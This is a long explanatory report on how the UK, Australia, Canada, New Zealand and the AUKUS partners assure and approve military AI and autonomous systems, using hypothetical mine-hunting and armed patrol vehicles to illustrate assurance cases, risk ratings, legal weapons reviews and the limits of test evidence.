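Suppose the Royal Navy wants an underwater vehicle to survey shipping channels for mines. The vehicle plans its own route, scans the seabed with sonar and uses trained software to mark objects that look like mines. Divers then destroy the marked objects. Ships will use the channels afterwards, so the most important question is how many mines the vehicle leaves unmarked.

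The case's top claim is that the vehicle leaves no more than 10 per cent of the mines unmarked in any channel it reports as surveyed. The claim applies only under stated operating conditions: a seabed of sand or mud, depths of 10 to 60 metres, currents below two knots, and five known types of mine that lie on the bottom. Three supporting claims divide up the permitted 10 per cent.

| Supporting claim | Share of mines it may lose | Evidence |
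|---|---|---|
| The vehicle scans the whole channel | 3% | Position logs from 40 sea trials, checked against beacons on the seabed |
| The software marks the mines that the vehicle scans | 5% | A trial with 200 dummy mines, of which the software missed four |
| The vehicle reports any stretch it can't survey properly, such as bare rock | 2% | Simulated surveys and 30 runs over rocky ground |

Four misses in 200 is a rate of 2 per cent, and the trial rules out a rate above about 4.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The second claim therefore seems to hold, and if the other two also hold, the top claim does too.

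Then a reviewer asks how long the dummies had been in the water. The trial team laid them the day before, but a real mine may lie in mud for months and sink into it. The team runs a new trial with 20 half-sunk dummies, and the software misses eight. If a quarter of the mines in a muddy channel have sunk this far, the software will miss 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 2%, or 11.5 per cent of them. That alone is enough to refute the top claim, although all the original evidence was accurate.

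Engineers sometimes call a challenge like this a defeater. Testing with another 2,000 dummies on top of the mud would not resolve it. The team could remove mud from the operating conditions, which would leave the navy with a less useful vehicle, or fit a sonar that can detect objects buried in mud and repeat the trial. The case still needs attention after approval. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), an American proposal built around explicit claims, includes a final phase for maintaining assurance while the system is in use. For the mine hunter, that might mean new trials after a winter of storms.

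### The University of York's methods

Researchers at the University of York have written two methods for building such cases. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), published in 2021, covers learned components. It has six stages: scoping, requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage includes a pattern for the matching part of the argument. For the mine hunter's software, developers at the requirements stage would turn "mark the mines" into a requirement to miss no more than 5 per cent of them. At the data stage, they would have to justify their choice of sonar images and might notice that none shows a half-sunk mine, but only if someone on the team knew that mines sink.

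York's other method, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), followed in 2022 and covers the whole vehicle. Developers define the vehicle's operating conditions, look for hazardous situations within them, and show what the vehicle does if it leaves them, which the third supporting claim covers. York can revise both methods, so developers should state in the case which version they followed.

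### From five principles to a directive

The UK Ministry of Defence set out five ethical principles for military AI in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (June 2022). Its *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) turns them into rules for ministry staff.

| Principle | What staff have to do | Example for the mine hunter |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centricity | Assess the effects on everyone the system touches | Consider fishing crews as well as the navy |
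| Responsibility | Establish who answers for the outcome and how people exercise control | Name the officer who declares a channel open |
| Understanding | Give each group the knowledge it needs | Warn operators about half-sunk mines |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Look for unintended bias and reduce harm | Check whether most training images come from one stretch of coast |
| Reliability | Demonstrate that the system is reliable, robust and secure | Measure the miss rate and test with decoys |

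Staff had the directive by May 2024, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). The public version followed in November. The ministry applies it to AI in systems ranging from autonomous vehicles to personnel software, but excludes search engines and low-risk office tools.

Version 1.1 appears to be the latest public text. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, discusses events of September 2025 and still cites that version. The ministry promised a review at least every two years, so the next is due by November 2026.

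The cover note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the tools it relies on were still in development. A team that can't yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. A requirement in the directive is therefore weak evidence that any particular system meets it.

American officials first ask whether a weapon falls into a category that needs senior review. The British directive lists no such categories. The ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does its job, and that developers could make almost any concept acceptable with enough human control. This avoids arguments about definitions, but it relies heavily on the people who assess each project.

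### Who approves which risks

Every use of AI gets an ethical risk rating based on how likely harm is and how severe it would be. The rating determines who must approve the project.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the Investment Approvals Committee |
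| Moderate or minor | The organisation that runs the project, such as the navy, which may delegate the decision |

AI that contributes to the use of physical force merits "special attention", as do novel and contentious uses. But weapons projects do not automatically go to ministers, and the ministry's central AI policy unit receives projects in these categories only if the ethical risk is high enough to need top-level ownership.

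The rating uses residual risk, which is the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. An unmarked mine could sink a ferry, so the risk from using the mine hunter alone might be rated severe. If a second vehicle checks each channel, the team might rate the risk moderate, and the navy could then approve the project itself. However, two vehicles with the same software will probably miss the same half-sunk mines. The lower rating is valid only if the safeguard works, which the assurance case has to establish. It would be safer for reviewers to test the main safeguards before the rating is used to decide how senior the approver should be.

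### Duties during a system's life

The directive gives each major defence organisation a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that processes for governing AI exist. The organisation's board sends an annual statement, backed by auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary. When a project moves from a laboratory to the navy, the directive requires the navy's officer to understand and accept the risk. It also recommends, but does not require, an ethics manager and independent ethics assurance for large or ethically risky projects.

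Developers have to keep separate data for training, testing and verification, and the verification data goes to a separate team. The UK Ministry of Defence wants the data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, criteria it takes from a 2021 paper by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, two of whom work at York. Balance can mean including a higher proportion of rare objects than the real world has. A typical stretch of seabed has no mines, so software trained on typical stretches could learn to mark nothing and still be right nearly every time.

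Testing must cover the approved operating conditions, realistic cases at their edges, and safe behaviour outside them. After an update, developers must test old and new behaviour. Operators monitor the surroundings and the AI's performance at an "appropriate" rate, and must take the system out of use if it behaves unacceptably. The buyer of a civilian product, such as a vehicle built to inspect pipelines, must work out how military conditions differ and test for those differences.

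The ministry accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual decision by a learned system, so it relies on tests of overall performance. One measure the directive suggests is "Globally At Least Equivalent", meaning that the new system performs no worse overall than whatever it replaces. Suppose crewed ships find 90 per cent of mines everywhere, while the new vehicle finds 98 per cent of those on the surface and 60 per cent of half-sunk ones. If one mine in five is half-sunk, the vehicle's average is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 60%, or 90.4 per cent. The vehicle passes, but an enemy who learns of the weakness will lay mines in muddy channels, where they are more likely to sink.

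Some systems may be impossible to assure well enough. In those cases, the directive forbids the use of AI.

### Rules for suppliers

The ministry must have the same confidence in AI it buys as in AI it builds. Project teams must require suppliers to demonstrate their competence, argue convincingly that any third-party software does not undermine confidence in the product, and document where their data came from. If the supplier's evidence is insufficient, the ministry may have to supplement it with its own assurance work.

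The wording is weaker on money and ownership. Contracts "should consider" support throughout the system's life, including access to data and algorithms. If the navy's contract for the mine hunter leaves this out, the navy may be unable to retrain the software on half-sunk mines, or even find out whether the supplier had any images of them.

### What the responsible officers reported

By October 2025, 17 organisations, ranging from the Army and the Royal Navy to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, had nominated a responsible officer. Over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and most had a good understanding of where they used AI. A minority were not yet using AI. The UK Ministry of Defence had also produced an ethical risk toolkit.

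The ministry describes its implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage". Every officer's statement identified a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people as the main problem. Organisations also reported a pressing need for more consistent contract terms. The officers do not develop, test or certify systems, and people closer to each project manage most of the risks. A good statement from the navy's officer would therefore show that a process for reviewing the mine hunter exists, but not that anyone had considered the effects of seabed mud.

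The report summarises what organisations wrote about themselves, and its conclusion that governance matches the level of AI activity is hard to check. It leaves out how many systems received each risk rating, how many the ministry rejected, and how many it took out of use. The closing summary includes a promise to act on the report's recommendations, but the published text does not list them.

### What the ethics panel asked for

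The ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel brings in outsiders, including academics, an engineer from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36. It met for the eleventh time on 3 December 2025, ten months after its previous meeting, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). Officials asked for its advice on updating the policy because the technology and the threats had changed since 2022.

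Members asked for more frequent meetings, a clear explanation of what "AI assurance" means, and a list of risks that includes cyber security and agentic AI (software that can carry out a series of steps by itself). They wanted the ministry to explain the limits of its AI products as well as the benefits, and to publish case studies showing who makes decisions besides the responsible officers. They also wanted the new text to cover the ethical risks of *not* using AI. Delaying the mine hunter, for example, may mean sending divers or a crewed ship into a minefield.

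Much of the discussion concerned decision aids. Members wanted designers to give people a real way to disagree with a machine, and suggested that commanders should be able to trace where AI had influenced the many small choices that lead up to an attack. A conventional assurance case for the mine hunter might cover only the marks on a chart. To meet the members' concerns, it would also have to cover the officer who reads the chart and whether she has time to question a stretch without any marks.

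The chair agreed to have officials draw up a plan of future meetings. The panel advises on policy, and nothing in the minutes suggests that it reviews the case for any particular system.

### Skills, data and contracts

An assurance case is only useful if the buyer can check it. CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, studied the supply of such checks in January 2026. Its *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* compares national security, defence and policing, and describes difficulties among both assurance providers and their customers. The evidence comes from interviews and focus groups, and the study does not count the systems that went without a proper review.

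The responsible officers had already reported the shortage of skilled people. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on workshops with people from the field, found that writing or auditing an assurance case for learned software takes great expertise in both safety and data science. A reviewer of the mine hunter's case would also need to know something about the seabed. Few people are likely to have all three kinds of knowledge, so the work probably needs at least a small team.

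The same workshops discussed suppliers who want to protect trade secrets. One option is a modular case, where the supplier hides the inner part and shows the customer only its conclusion. The sonar company could then state that its software misses fewer than 5 per cent of mines without showing the images behind the figure. The navy could still lay its own dummy mines and count the misses, which would be better evidence than the supplier's word. But if the vehicle failed, the navy would not know whether the training images, the sonar or the mud had caused it.

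Contracts seem to be the weakest point. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a 2026 policy brief, finds that Britain has no separate route for buying software or AI, so AI projects are subject to assumptions designed for hardware. A model that tested well may perform badly six months later as conditions change and adversaries adapt. The directive requires monitoring and the ministry's procurement model allows for repeated upgrades, but CSIS finds that neither has yet produced concrete contract terms.

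"At an appropriate rate" is too vague for a contract, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the software's miss rate has risen unnoticed from 2 to 10 per cent. If the contract pays for 50 dummy mines every quarter, and four or more misses trigger an investigation, the navy has a 75 per cent chance of catching the change in the next check. With ten dummies and a threshold of two misses, the chance is about 26 per cent. Both schemes give a false alarm in about one check in 60, so the difference comes from the amount of testing.

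The law firm Burges Salmon regards the ministry's AI Practitioner's Handbook as an important sign of how the ministry expects suppliers to design and assure AI, and tells them to expect closer attention to how they document their risks. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) goes through the directive's requirements to examine the practical challenges of applying them. This method can show where the wording is unclear to teams, but not how often that has caused problems in real projects.

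Meanwhile, the government wants faster results. In June 2026 the Defence Secretary and other senior leaders argued for AI in an open letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*. The government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* announced a unit that reports to the head of the armed forces and is exempt from standard financial and procedural controls. Its first tasks include intelligence analysis and military planning. The government promises responsible use, but it is unclear whether the exemptions affect any of the checks in JSP 936.

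Critics doubt that the safeguards will keep up. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, note that the new government has strengthened its commitment to military AI. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) argues that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards put human control in doubt. The ministry's own report supports part of Overton's argument, because in it the ministry admits to shortages of the people who would have to check contractors' work.

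### Can a case leave out bad news?

The people who write an assurance case usually want approval, and they choose the evidence. Suppose the mine hunter's developer ran 12 trials with 20 dummies each. In ten of them, the software missed 4 of the 200 dummies. In the other two, over soft mud, it missed 16 of 40, and the developer left those results out because the sonar was "not yet properly adjusted". The developer therefore reports a miss rate of 2 per cent in the case. Across all 12 trials, the rate is 20 in 240, or 8.3 per cent, which is above the permitted 5 per cent.

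An RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that those involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. They were not necessarily dishonest, since people who expect to find that a system is safe may stop looking for dangers too early.

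Defenders of assurance cases reply that reviewers should be independent and that a case should include the evidence against its own claims. The developer could register every trial in advance, report all the results and justify any exclusion. The case could also list each known challenge, with an answer or a note that there isn't one yet. The directive partly follows this approach. It requires models to come with information for assessing their risks, which should include known errors and weaknesses, and it provides for a separate verification team. Independent ethics assurance is only a recommendation.

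The Nimrod was lost even though its safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave criticised QinetiQ for approving the work without examining it properly. Besides independence, a useful challenger needs time, expertise, access to the discarded results and enough money to run a trial with half-sunk dummies. The ministry's organisations already say they lack expertise.

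Competent reviewers may still disagree about a case. Participants in the 2022 workshops found it difficult to establish objective criteria for accepting one, and developers can choose between different guidelines for writing one. One auditor might accept 20 half-sunk dummies, while another might ask for 200. A written argument at least lets them see where they disagree. The reviewer could ask about the mud because the case listed it among the operating conditions. A bare report of 98 per cent success would have given her much less to question.

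### The four answers for Britain

Outsiders can read the general rules but not the assurance cases. The second part of JSP 936, which contains the ethical risk toolkit, is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a set of AI ethics cards for defence projects. Here too, officials could publish yearly totals without revealing any system's weaknesses.

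| Question | Answer under the 2024 directive |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | The organisation running the project for lower risks, a defence-wide body for major ones, and the Second Permanent Under-Secretary or exceptionally ministers for the highest |
| On what evidence? | An ethical risk assessment, legal advice, and test and safety evidence in proportion to the risk, with no general pass mark |
| What change triggers a new review? | A material change in scope or outputs that may alter the risk; updates also require new tests, and a new context of use requires a fresh look at human control |
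| What does the ministry publish? | The principles, the first part of the directive, a summary of the responsible officers' findings and the ethics panel's minutes, but no known list of systems, risk ratings or assurance cases |

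## How Australia, Canada and New Zealand approach assurance

Australia's government argues that people can control an autonomous weapon without approving each shot, provided they control enough of the decisions that lead up to it. It made this argument in a 2019 paper for the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (listed in Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*).

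### Control over a weapon's whole life

Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, uses an ordinary rifle to explain the system. Long before a soldier fires it, a government has decided to buy it, testers have checked its performance, lawyers have checked that the army can use it lawfully, and instructors have trained the soldier. Orders then limit when the soldier may shoot.

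The system has nine stages and can span decades. Sanders, a former legal officer in the Australian Army, describes several of them, and the table applies five of the stages to the armed patrol vehicle.

| Stage | What people might decide about the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Government direction | Ministers decide whether the forces should have a vehicle that chooses its own targets |
| Testing and verification | Engineers measure how often it mistakes a farm worker for a raider |
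| Legal review before service | Lawyers approve it only for areas that civilians cannot enter |
| Rules of engagement and targeting directives | A commander lets it fire only at night, when no deliveries are due |
| After-action evaluation | Officers investigate a mistaken shot and send their findings back to the people at every other stage |

Sanders writes that, on this view, a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human involvement after the decision to deploy it. The designers would have to deal with proportionality, which the vehicle's software cannot judge well. They could lock the gun everywhere except in a fenced strip where no civilian can be, so that the vehicle never has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. But the vehicle then couldn't defend the main gate, where farm workers pass every day.

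Several layers of control should catch more mistakes than one, but only to the extent that they are independent. The lawyers and the commander rely largely on the testers' report, so if nobody tested the vehicle in low sun, all three will probably miss any fault that low sun causes.

Sanders thinks two of the system's strengths could also be weaknesses. The system mostly describes what a modern military already does, so it costs little and staff understand it, but they may adopt it in name only, without asking what autonomy changes. It also spreads decisions over many stages, which lets each official assume that someone else has checked the law.

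She also finds that the structure still lacks legal standards. Testers can count how often a bullet hits its target at a given range, but for the armed vehicle, somebody first has to decide how reliably it must recognise a raider and how quickly it must abandon a shot when a farm worker walks into the line of fire. Until then, nobody can say whether a test result counts for or against approval.

### Reviewing what the software does

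The requirement to conduct legal reviews is firmer. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Instruction Administrative Policy* (2020) requires staff to involve the department's lawyers whenever they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new or materially modified weapon, including at every formal decision gate. No such weapon may enter service without a legal review. The department released this passage under freedom of information law and withheld most of the document as irrelevant to the request.

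The instruction gives July 2023 as its period of effect, and it is unclear what replaced it. Defence has since told a parliamentary inquiry that it reviews weapons before acquisition as well as before operational use, according to the Australian Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*. If lawyers review the armed vehicle only before it enters service, the department may already have paid for fifty of them, and the review would come too late to prevent a bad purchase.

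Australia explained its process to other states in a 2018 working paper, *The Australian Article 36 Review Process*, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists among its documents. Colonel Damian Copeland, the Australian Defence Force's director of operations and international law, describes how reviews of autonomous weapons might have to change in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). A traditional review has four steps:

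1. Decide whether the item counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare.
2. Check whether any treaty specifically bans or restricts it.
3. Check whether it causes unnecessary suffering or strikes indiscriminately.
4. Apply any further limits in national policy.

These steps concern the weapon's normal or expected use. They generally leave out the rules on choosing targets, because a rifle doesn't choose targets and the soldier's commander is responsible for that choice. The armed vehicle performs part of the commander's role, so Copeland proposes adding a "functional review" of the software that performs it.

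Reviewers would select a targeting function, such as telling raiders from farm workers, and identify the rules that govern it and the standard it must meet. They would then obtain performance data for each setting where the forces plan to use the vehicle, analyse the legal risk, and decide how much human control the law requires. They would also confirm who is responsible and note any problems with reliability, predictability or explainability. Engineers would test the function in realistic scenarios that vary in terrain, weather and tactical situation.

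The same software can pass in one setting and fail in another, even if its error rates don't change. Suppose that it correctly labels 95 per cent of raiders and wrongly labels 1 per cent of farm workers as raiders. In the fenced strip, where perhaps half the people who turn up are raiders, the chance that a person with the label really is one is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.01)

or about 99 per cent. At the main gate, where one person in a thousand is a raider, the same calculation gives about 9 per cent. More than nine out of ten people whom the vehicle labels as raiders there would be farm workers. Lawyers who saw only the error rates might approve both uses.

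Copeland also suggests extending reviews across the weapon's life. Lawyers would tell designers about the relevant law at the start, decide whether the weapon is legal before anyone uses it in war, and keep checking afterwards. The defence force has rewritten its internal review guide in three parts, the last of which is based on the functional review. In March 2024 Copeland expected a trial of 12 to 24 months, which should have ended by March 2026. It is unclear what the results were, or whether the functional review is now compulsory.

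Australia has also tried to spread these ideas. It had hosted three expert workshops on legal reviews by August 2025, according to the Australian Government's *Australia's Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report* (2025). *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the third. Australian Defence Magazine's *Lawful by Design Industry Workshop* advertises a one-day event for companies on building in legal safeguards well before the formal review. This advice is useful to the vehicle's designers because they can add a lock on the gun far more cheaply before production begins.

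### The defence AI policy of March 2026

Until recently, Australia had no published policy covering all military AI. A government-wide AI policy took effect in September 2024, but that version did not apply to the defence portfolio, according to the Australian Government Architecture website. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) now covers everything from weapons to office software, from research to decommissioning. Staff must obey the law, follow five principles and control risks in proportion to their likely consequences. The principles, which resemble the British ones, include accountability, reliability and attention to the effects on people.

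The policy partly addresses Sanders's worry about scattered responsibility. At every stage, one identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, must answer for the AI system. When the patrol vehicle moves from the buyers to the air force, the outgoing officer must document its risks, limitations and controls and explain them to the next one. Officers can't transfer accountability to a machine, and they remain accountable for tasks they delegate. However, the handover covers only known problems. If the testers never drove the vehicle towards the sunrise, the documents won't tell the new officer about its weakness in those conditions.

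The Accountable Officer also chooses the "control model", or how people supervise the system. A guard might approve each shot, watch and intervene, or work with the vehicle as part of a team. Examples of Accountable Officers in the policy include capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities. These people may be under pressure to get the vehicle into service, so it is questionable whether they alone should decide how much human control it needs. Australia's policy has no equivalent of the American panel of three senior officials or the British rule that sends the highest risks to the top of the ministry. The policy builds on existing governance, so other defence procedures may fill that gap, but it does not specify which ones.

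The Australian policy looks stricter about explaining individual decisions than the British directive. It requires that people be able to trace the function of AI and the relationship between its inputs and outputs. For the patrol vehicle, a log that links each picture to the resulting label might be enough, although it wouldn't show why the software mistook a rake for a rifle. The people applying the principle decide whether such a log complies.

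An article on The Cove argues that commanders have principles but no operational standard. It describes a hypothetical commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's AI, and who must ask a legal officer whether to follow the ally's standard or Australia's. The article suggests that units write their own procedures in the meantime. For example, they could require a second person in authority to approve AI-recommended strikes above a set level of risk to civilians, and have staff flag any recommendation from a recently updated model.

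The article also calls for a new legal review when a model that supports targeting decisions is updated or replaced. Under the policy, staff must seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity, and reviews may be necessary at several stages. This goes further than the article suggests when it says the policy promises a review only at acquisition. But the phrase "as required throughout the technology life cycle" does not specify whether a particular update requires a review. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines what states must review when weapons use AI, so the question isn't limited to Australia.

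### The ethical-AI method and the research centre

Australian researchers produced practical tools well before the policy appeared. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a DST Group report from 2020, sorts ethical issues under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. A project team starts with a checklist, then uses a risk matrix to record each ethical risk, what the team will do about it and who is responsible. On riskier projects, the contractor also writes a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan. For the patrol vehicle, one row of the matrix might list the risk to farm workers near the fence, propose trials at dusk and name an engineer to run them.

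The method is research guidance, so a team can complete every form, find a serious problem and still proceed. Devitt and Copeland (2021), in *Australia's approach to AI governance in security and Defence*, compare ethical frameworks, but the commitment they describe for all new weapons is legal review. The 2026 policy covers several of the same subjects as the method but does not list it as a related document. Teams may still use the method, and its matrix would be a sensible way to record the risks an Accountable Officer must accept.

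The Trusted Autonomous Systems research centre, which followed DST Group's Tyche programme, worked on similar problems with industry and universities. It developed the idea of "minimally-just autonomy" with the University of New South Wales in Canberra. According to The Cove, this sets a minimum ethical standard that requires a weapon to recognise and avoid attacking protected objects and people signalling surrender. This requirement is easier to test than software's ability to judge whether an attack is right, because it is narrower. Engineers could show the weapon 1,000 pictures of marked ambulances and count how many it would fire on. An enemy might paint the same marks on a lorry full of explosives, but the requirement is meant to prevent attacks on real ambulances.

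The centre published a voluntary code of practice for regulators and industry on autonomous and remotely operated vessels. Such a code can help a small boatbuilder that has never dealt with the maritime regulator, but following it does not amount to approval of the boat. The government originally funded the centre for seven years from 2017, so that funding would have run out around 2024. It is unclear whether the centre has continued in any form since.

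### What Parliament could check

Members of Parliament have examined these arrangements twice in recent years. In the first inquiry, the Australian Human Rights Commission called legal reviews a critical safeguard but said they lacked transparency and accountability. No mechanism forces a state to carry one out, and the state need not publish the result. A University of Queensland research group, commenting before the 2026 policy, described Defence's AI policy as "confused and convoluted". The subcommittee nevertheless concluded that existing law, including Article 36, was adequate. It added that Defence would need test frameworks to verify and validate AI-enabled weapons before they entered service.

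In the second inquiry, published as the Australian Parliament's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*, the committee reported receiving limited evidence about how Defence ensures compliance, yet it was satisfied that the defence force complies. It then recommended that the government make sure the rules on autonomous systems are fit for purpose. Members may have had good reasons for their confidence, but their report gives readers little they can check.

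An Australian air force commander said in evidence in November 2025 that the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside crewed ones, had flown more than 100 times, for about 170 hours in all. He called it semi-autonomous and said a person is always in control. The next month, the government announced A$1.4 billion for an initial operational fleet. Flight hours alone do not show how safe an aircraft is. Even if the Ghost Bat had suffered no serious failure in 170 hours, that record would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates higher than about one every 57 hours. Defence presumably holds much better evidence from simulation and component tests.

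### Canada's research and advice

Canada's public record covers research on autonomous systems better than it covers their approval. Defence Research and Development Canada, whose work on operators' trust appeared at Jervis Bay, gathers evidence that the armed forces can use when choosing equipment.

DRDC's *Impact Report 2025* (2025) describes radar recordings that DRDC scientists made of uncrewed boats and small, slow drones that are hard to detect. The scientists labelled what each recording showed. Engineers can use the recordings to train AI and to validate it, provided they keep separate ones for each purpose.

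The agency also ran a test environment for 19 counter-drone technologies from outside innovators and advanced three of them. It can use such tests to choose which inventions to support further, but passing them does not mean a system is fit for service. In another exercise, an analysis tool processed more than 24,000 fictitious social media messages and detected disinformation. The report calls this a success but does not say how many messages the tool missed or wrongly flagged.

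One project shows how research can reach the people who approve spending. DRDC organised working groups on subjects such as wargaming and human-system integration for a new command and control system. The department's digital services branch used their results to brief the Defence Capability Board as part of the project's approval process. The scientists did not make the decision, and the report does not describe any safety standard that the system had to meet.

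Canada must carry out legal reviews of new weapons, including autonomous ones. Neither DRDC's report nor the partnerships section of Canada's defence AI strategy sets out a further binding procedure for autonomous weapons. Canada may still have one, since a research report and a plan for cooperation are unlikely places to publish it.

### New Zealand's position on autonomous weapons

New Zealand has been clearer about what it wants other countries to ban. Phil Twyford, then the minister for disarmament and arms control, said fully autonomous weapons could create "a continuous global battlefield", according to The Strategist's *Should Australia be lawsless*. He wanted a treaty "prohibiting and regulating unacceptable autonomous weapons systems". The word "unacceptable" suggests he would have accepted some systems under regulation, although the article says he supported an outright ban. It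 also reports that Canada had hedged its position, while the United States considered a pre-emptive ban premature and Britain thought one could be counterproductive.

New Zealand shares defence research with partners that opposed the treaty it wanted. It can do both because most of the research has uses that no such treaty would restrict. An unarmed patrol vehicle that chooses its own route isn't a weapon, and better ways of testing it would help both supporters and opponents of the treaty. But a minister's view on a treaty is no guide to what evidence a New Zealand officer should demand before buying that vehicle. It is also unclear whether later governments have kept Twyford's position.

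TTCP gives New Zealand's small defence laboratory access to far more research than it could do alone. New Zealand contributed to the Jervis Bay trials and was one of eight countries represented at Australia's second workshop on legal reviews. None of this shows that New Zealand has approved a system based on an ally's tests, although it has an obvious reason to use such tests because it has few test ranges of its own.

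Borrowed evidence would need checking against local conditions. Suppose that Australia's testers ran the patrol vehicle 299 times without a failure, but only 15 of those runs were in the rain. The 299 runs rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent in the conditions the Australians sampled, but the 15 wet runs rule out only a rate above about 18 per cent. New Zealand's laboratory could count those 15 runs, but it would need 284 more failure-free runs in the rain to reach the 1 per cent standard there.

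### Guidance, and rules that can stop a purchase

The four questions from the American and British cases have much fuller answers for Australia than for the other two countries.

| Question | Australia | Canada | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Accountable Officer answers for each stage; lawyers review weapons | Unclear for autonomous systems; DRDC advises | Unclear for autonomous systems |
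| On what evidence? | Tests, documented risks and legal advice, with no public pass mark | A legal review for weapons; trials and data from DRDC may inform purchases | A legal review for weapons; any use of allies' tests is unclear |
| What triggers a new review? | A material modification to a weapon; no specific public trigger for a model update | No specific public trigger identified for a model update | No specific public trigger identified for a model update |
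| What is published? | The AI policy, papers on legal reviews and parliamentary evidence, but not the outcomes of individual reviews | An AI strategy and summaries of research | Ministerial statements on a treaty |

These documents differ in how binding they are, and their titles are a poor guide to this. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* contains detailed tools, but officers are free to ignore them. The 2020 instruction has only a few lines on weapons, but they bar a weapon from service until lawyers have reviewed it. The Australian Government adds that it will not deploy a capability it can't use lawfully. The 2026 policy falls in between because staff must follow it, but much depends on what an Accountable Officer considers proportionate.

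Even a binding legal review stops only some bad purchases. If the armed vehicle can't tell raiders from farm workers, a functional review should expose the problem, and lawyers could refuse or restrict its use. But an unarmed vehicle that often drives into ditches doesn't break the law of war and may not need a weapons review. The Accountable Officer would then be responsible for stopping the purchase, and may be the person who asked for the vehicle.

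## AUKUS trials and the sharing of test evidence

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States plan to develop sensors and weapons that fit the uncrewed underwater vehicles of all three countries, with the first due in 2027. Each navy will then have to decide how far to rely on tests that an ally ran. The plan is part of AUKUS, a security partnership that the three countries formed in 2021. Under Pillar I of AUKUS, Australia is to receive nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers other advanced technology, including AI, autonomy and electronic warfare.

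### Research exchange and fielded equipment

TTCP pools research but does not develop particular weapons, whereas Pillar II is supposed to put equipment into service. David Nockels, the Australian official responsible for this work, described the undersea project as a way to get advanced capabilities to the three armed forces faster (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). Pillar II has been slow to deliver. National Law Review's *AUKUS Announces Its First Pillar II Signature Project* (2026) notes criticism of its progress, and Baird Maritime's *AUKUS pillar two lunges for an operational capability* quotes John Healey, then Britain's defence secretary, admitting that the partners had "talked too much and delivered too little".

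Canada and New Zealand belong to TTCP but not to AUKUS. The US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Collaboration Advancing Capabilities in Indo-Pacific Region, Austin Says* mentions talks with both about contributing to Pillar II.

The difference in purpose changes what counts as a useful trial. Researchers can learn a lot from a vehicle that gets lost, even if they never find out how often it would happen, but a navy that intends to buy the vehicle needs to know how often.

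### Models that change in flight

The partners held their first joint AI and autonomy trial in Salisbury, England, in April 2023. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, credits them with two "world firsts", apparently at this trial. They retrained AI models in flight and exchanged models between countries, using a swarm that detected and tracked military targets in real time.

Both abilities would help in a war, where an enemy might repaint its vehicles overnight, but they also make test results go out of date sooner. If engineers test a detection model on Monday and retrain it over the target area on Tuesday, the drone lands with a model that nobody has tested. And if a British drone loads an American model, the two countries may have tested the drone and the model thoroughly but never together.

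One precaution would be to keep a fixed set of 500 pictures on board and let the drone switch to a retrained model only if it scores at least as well on them as the old one. This would catch a model that no longer recognises tanks, but not one that has started to label tractors as tanks if the set includes no tractors. No accuracy figures from before and after the retraining appear to be public.

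### The TORVICE trial

In the Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment (TORVICE) trial in late 2023, British and American ground vehicles carried out missions in South Australia while Australian scientists tried to disrupt them. The scientists used electronic warfare, electro-optical lasers and attacks on position, navigation and timing systems such as GPS, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2024). The unarmed vehicles represented autonomous launchers and other uncrewed ground vehicles on missions that included long-range strikes. *AI & Autonomy Collaboration Advanced by AUKUS Trial* (Wylie, 2024) reports that the vehicles completed or attempted "a large number of missions", such as scouting a route.

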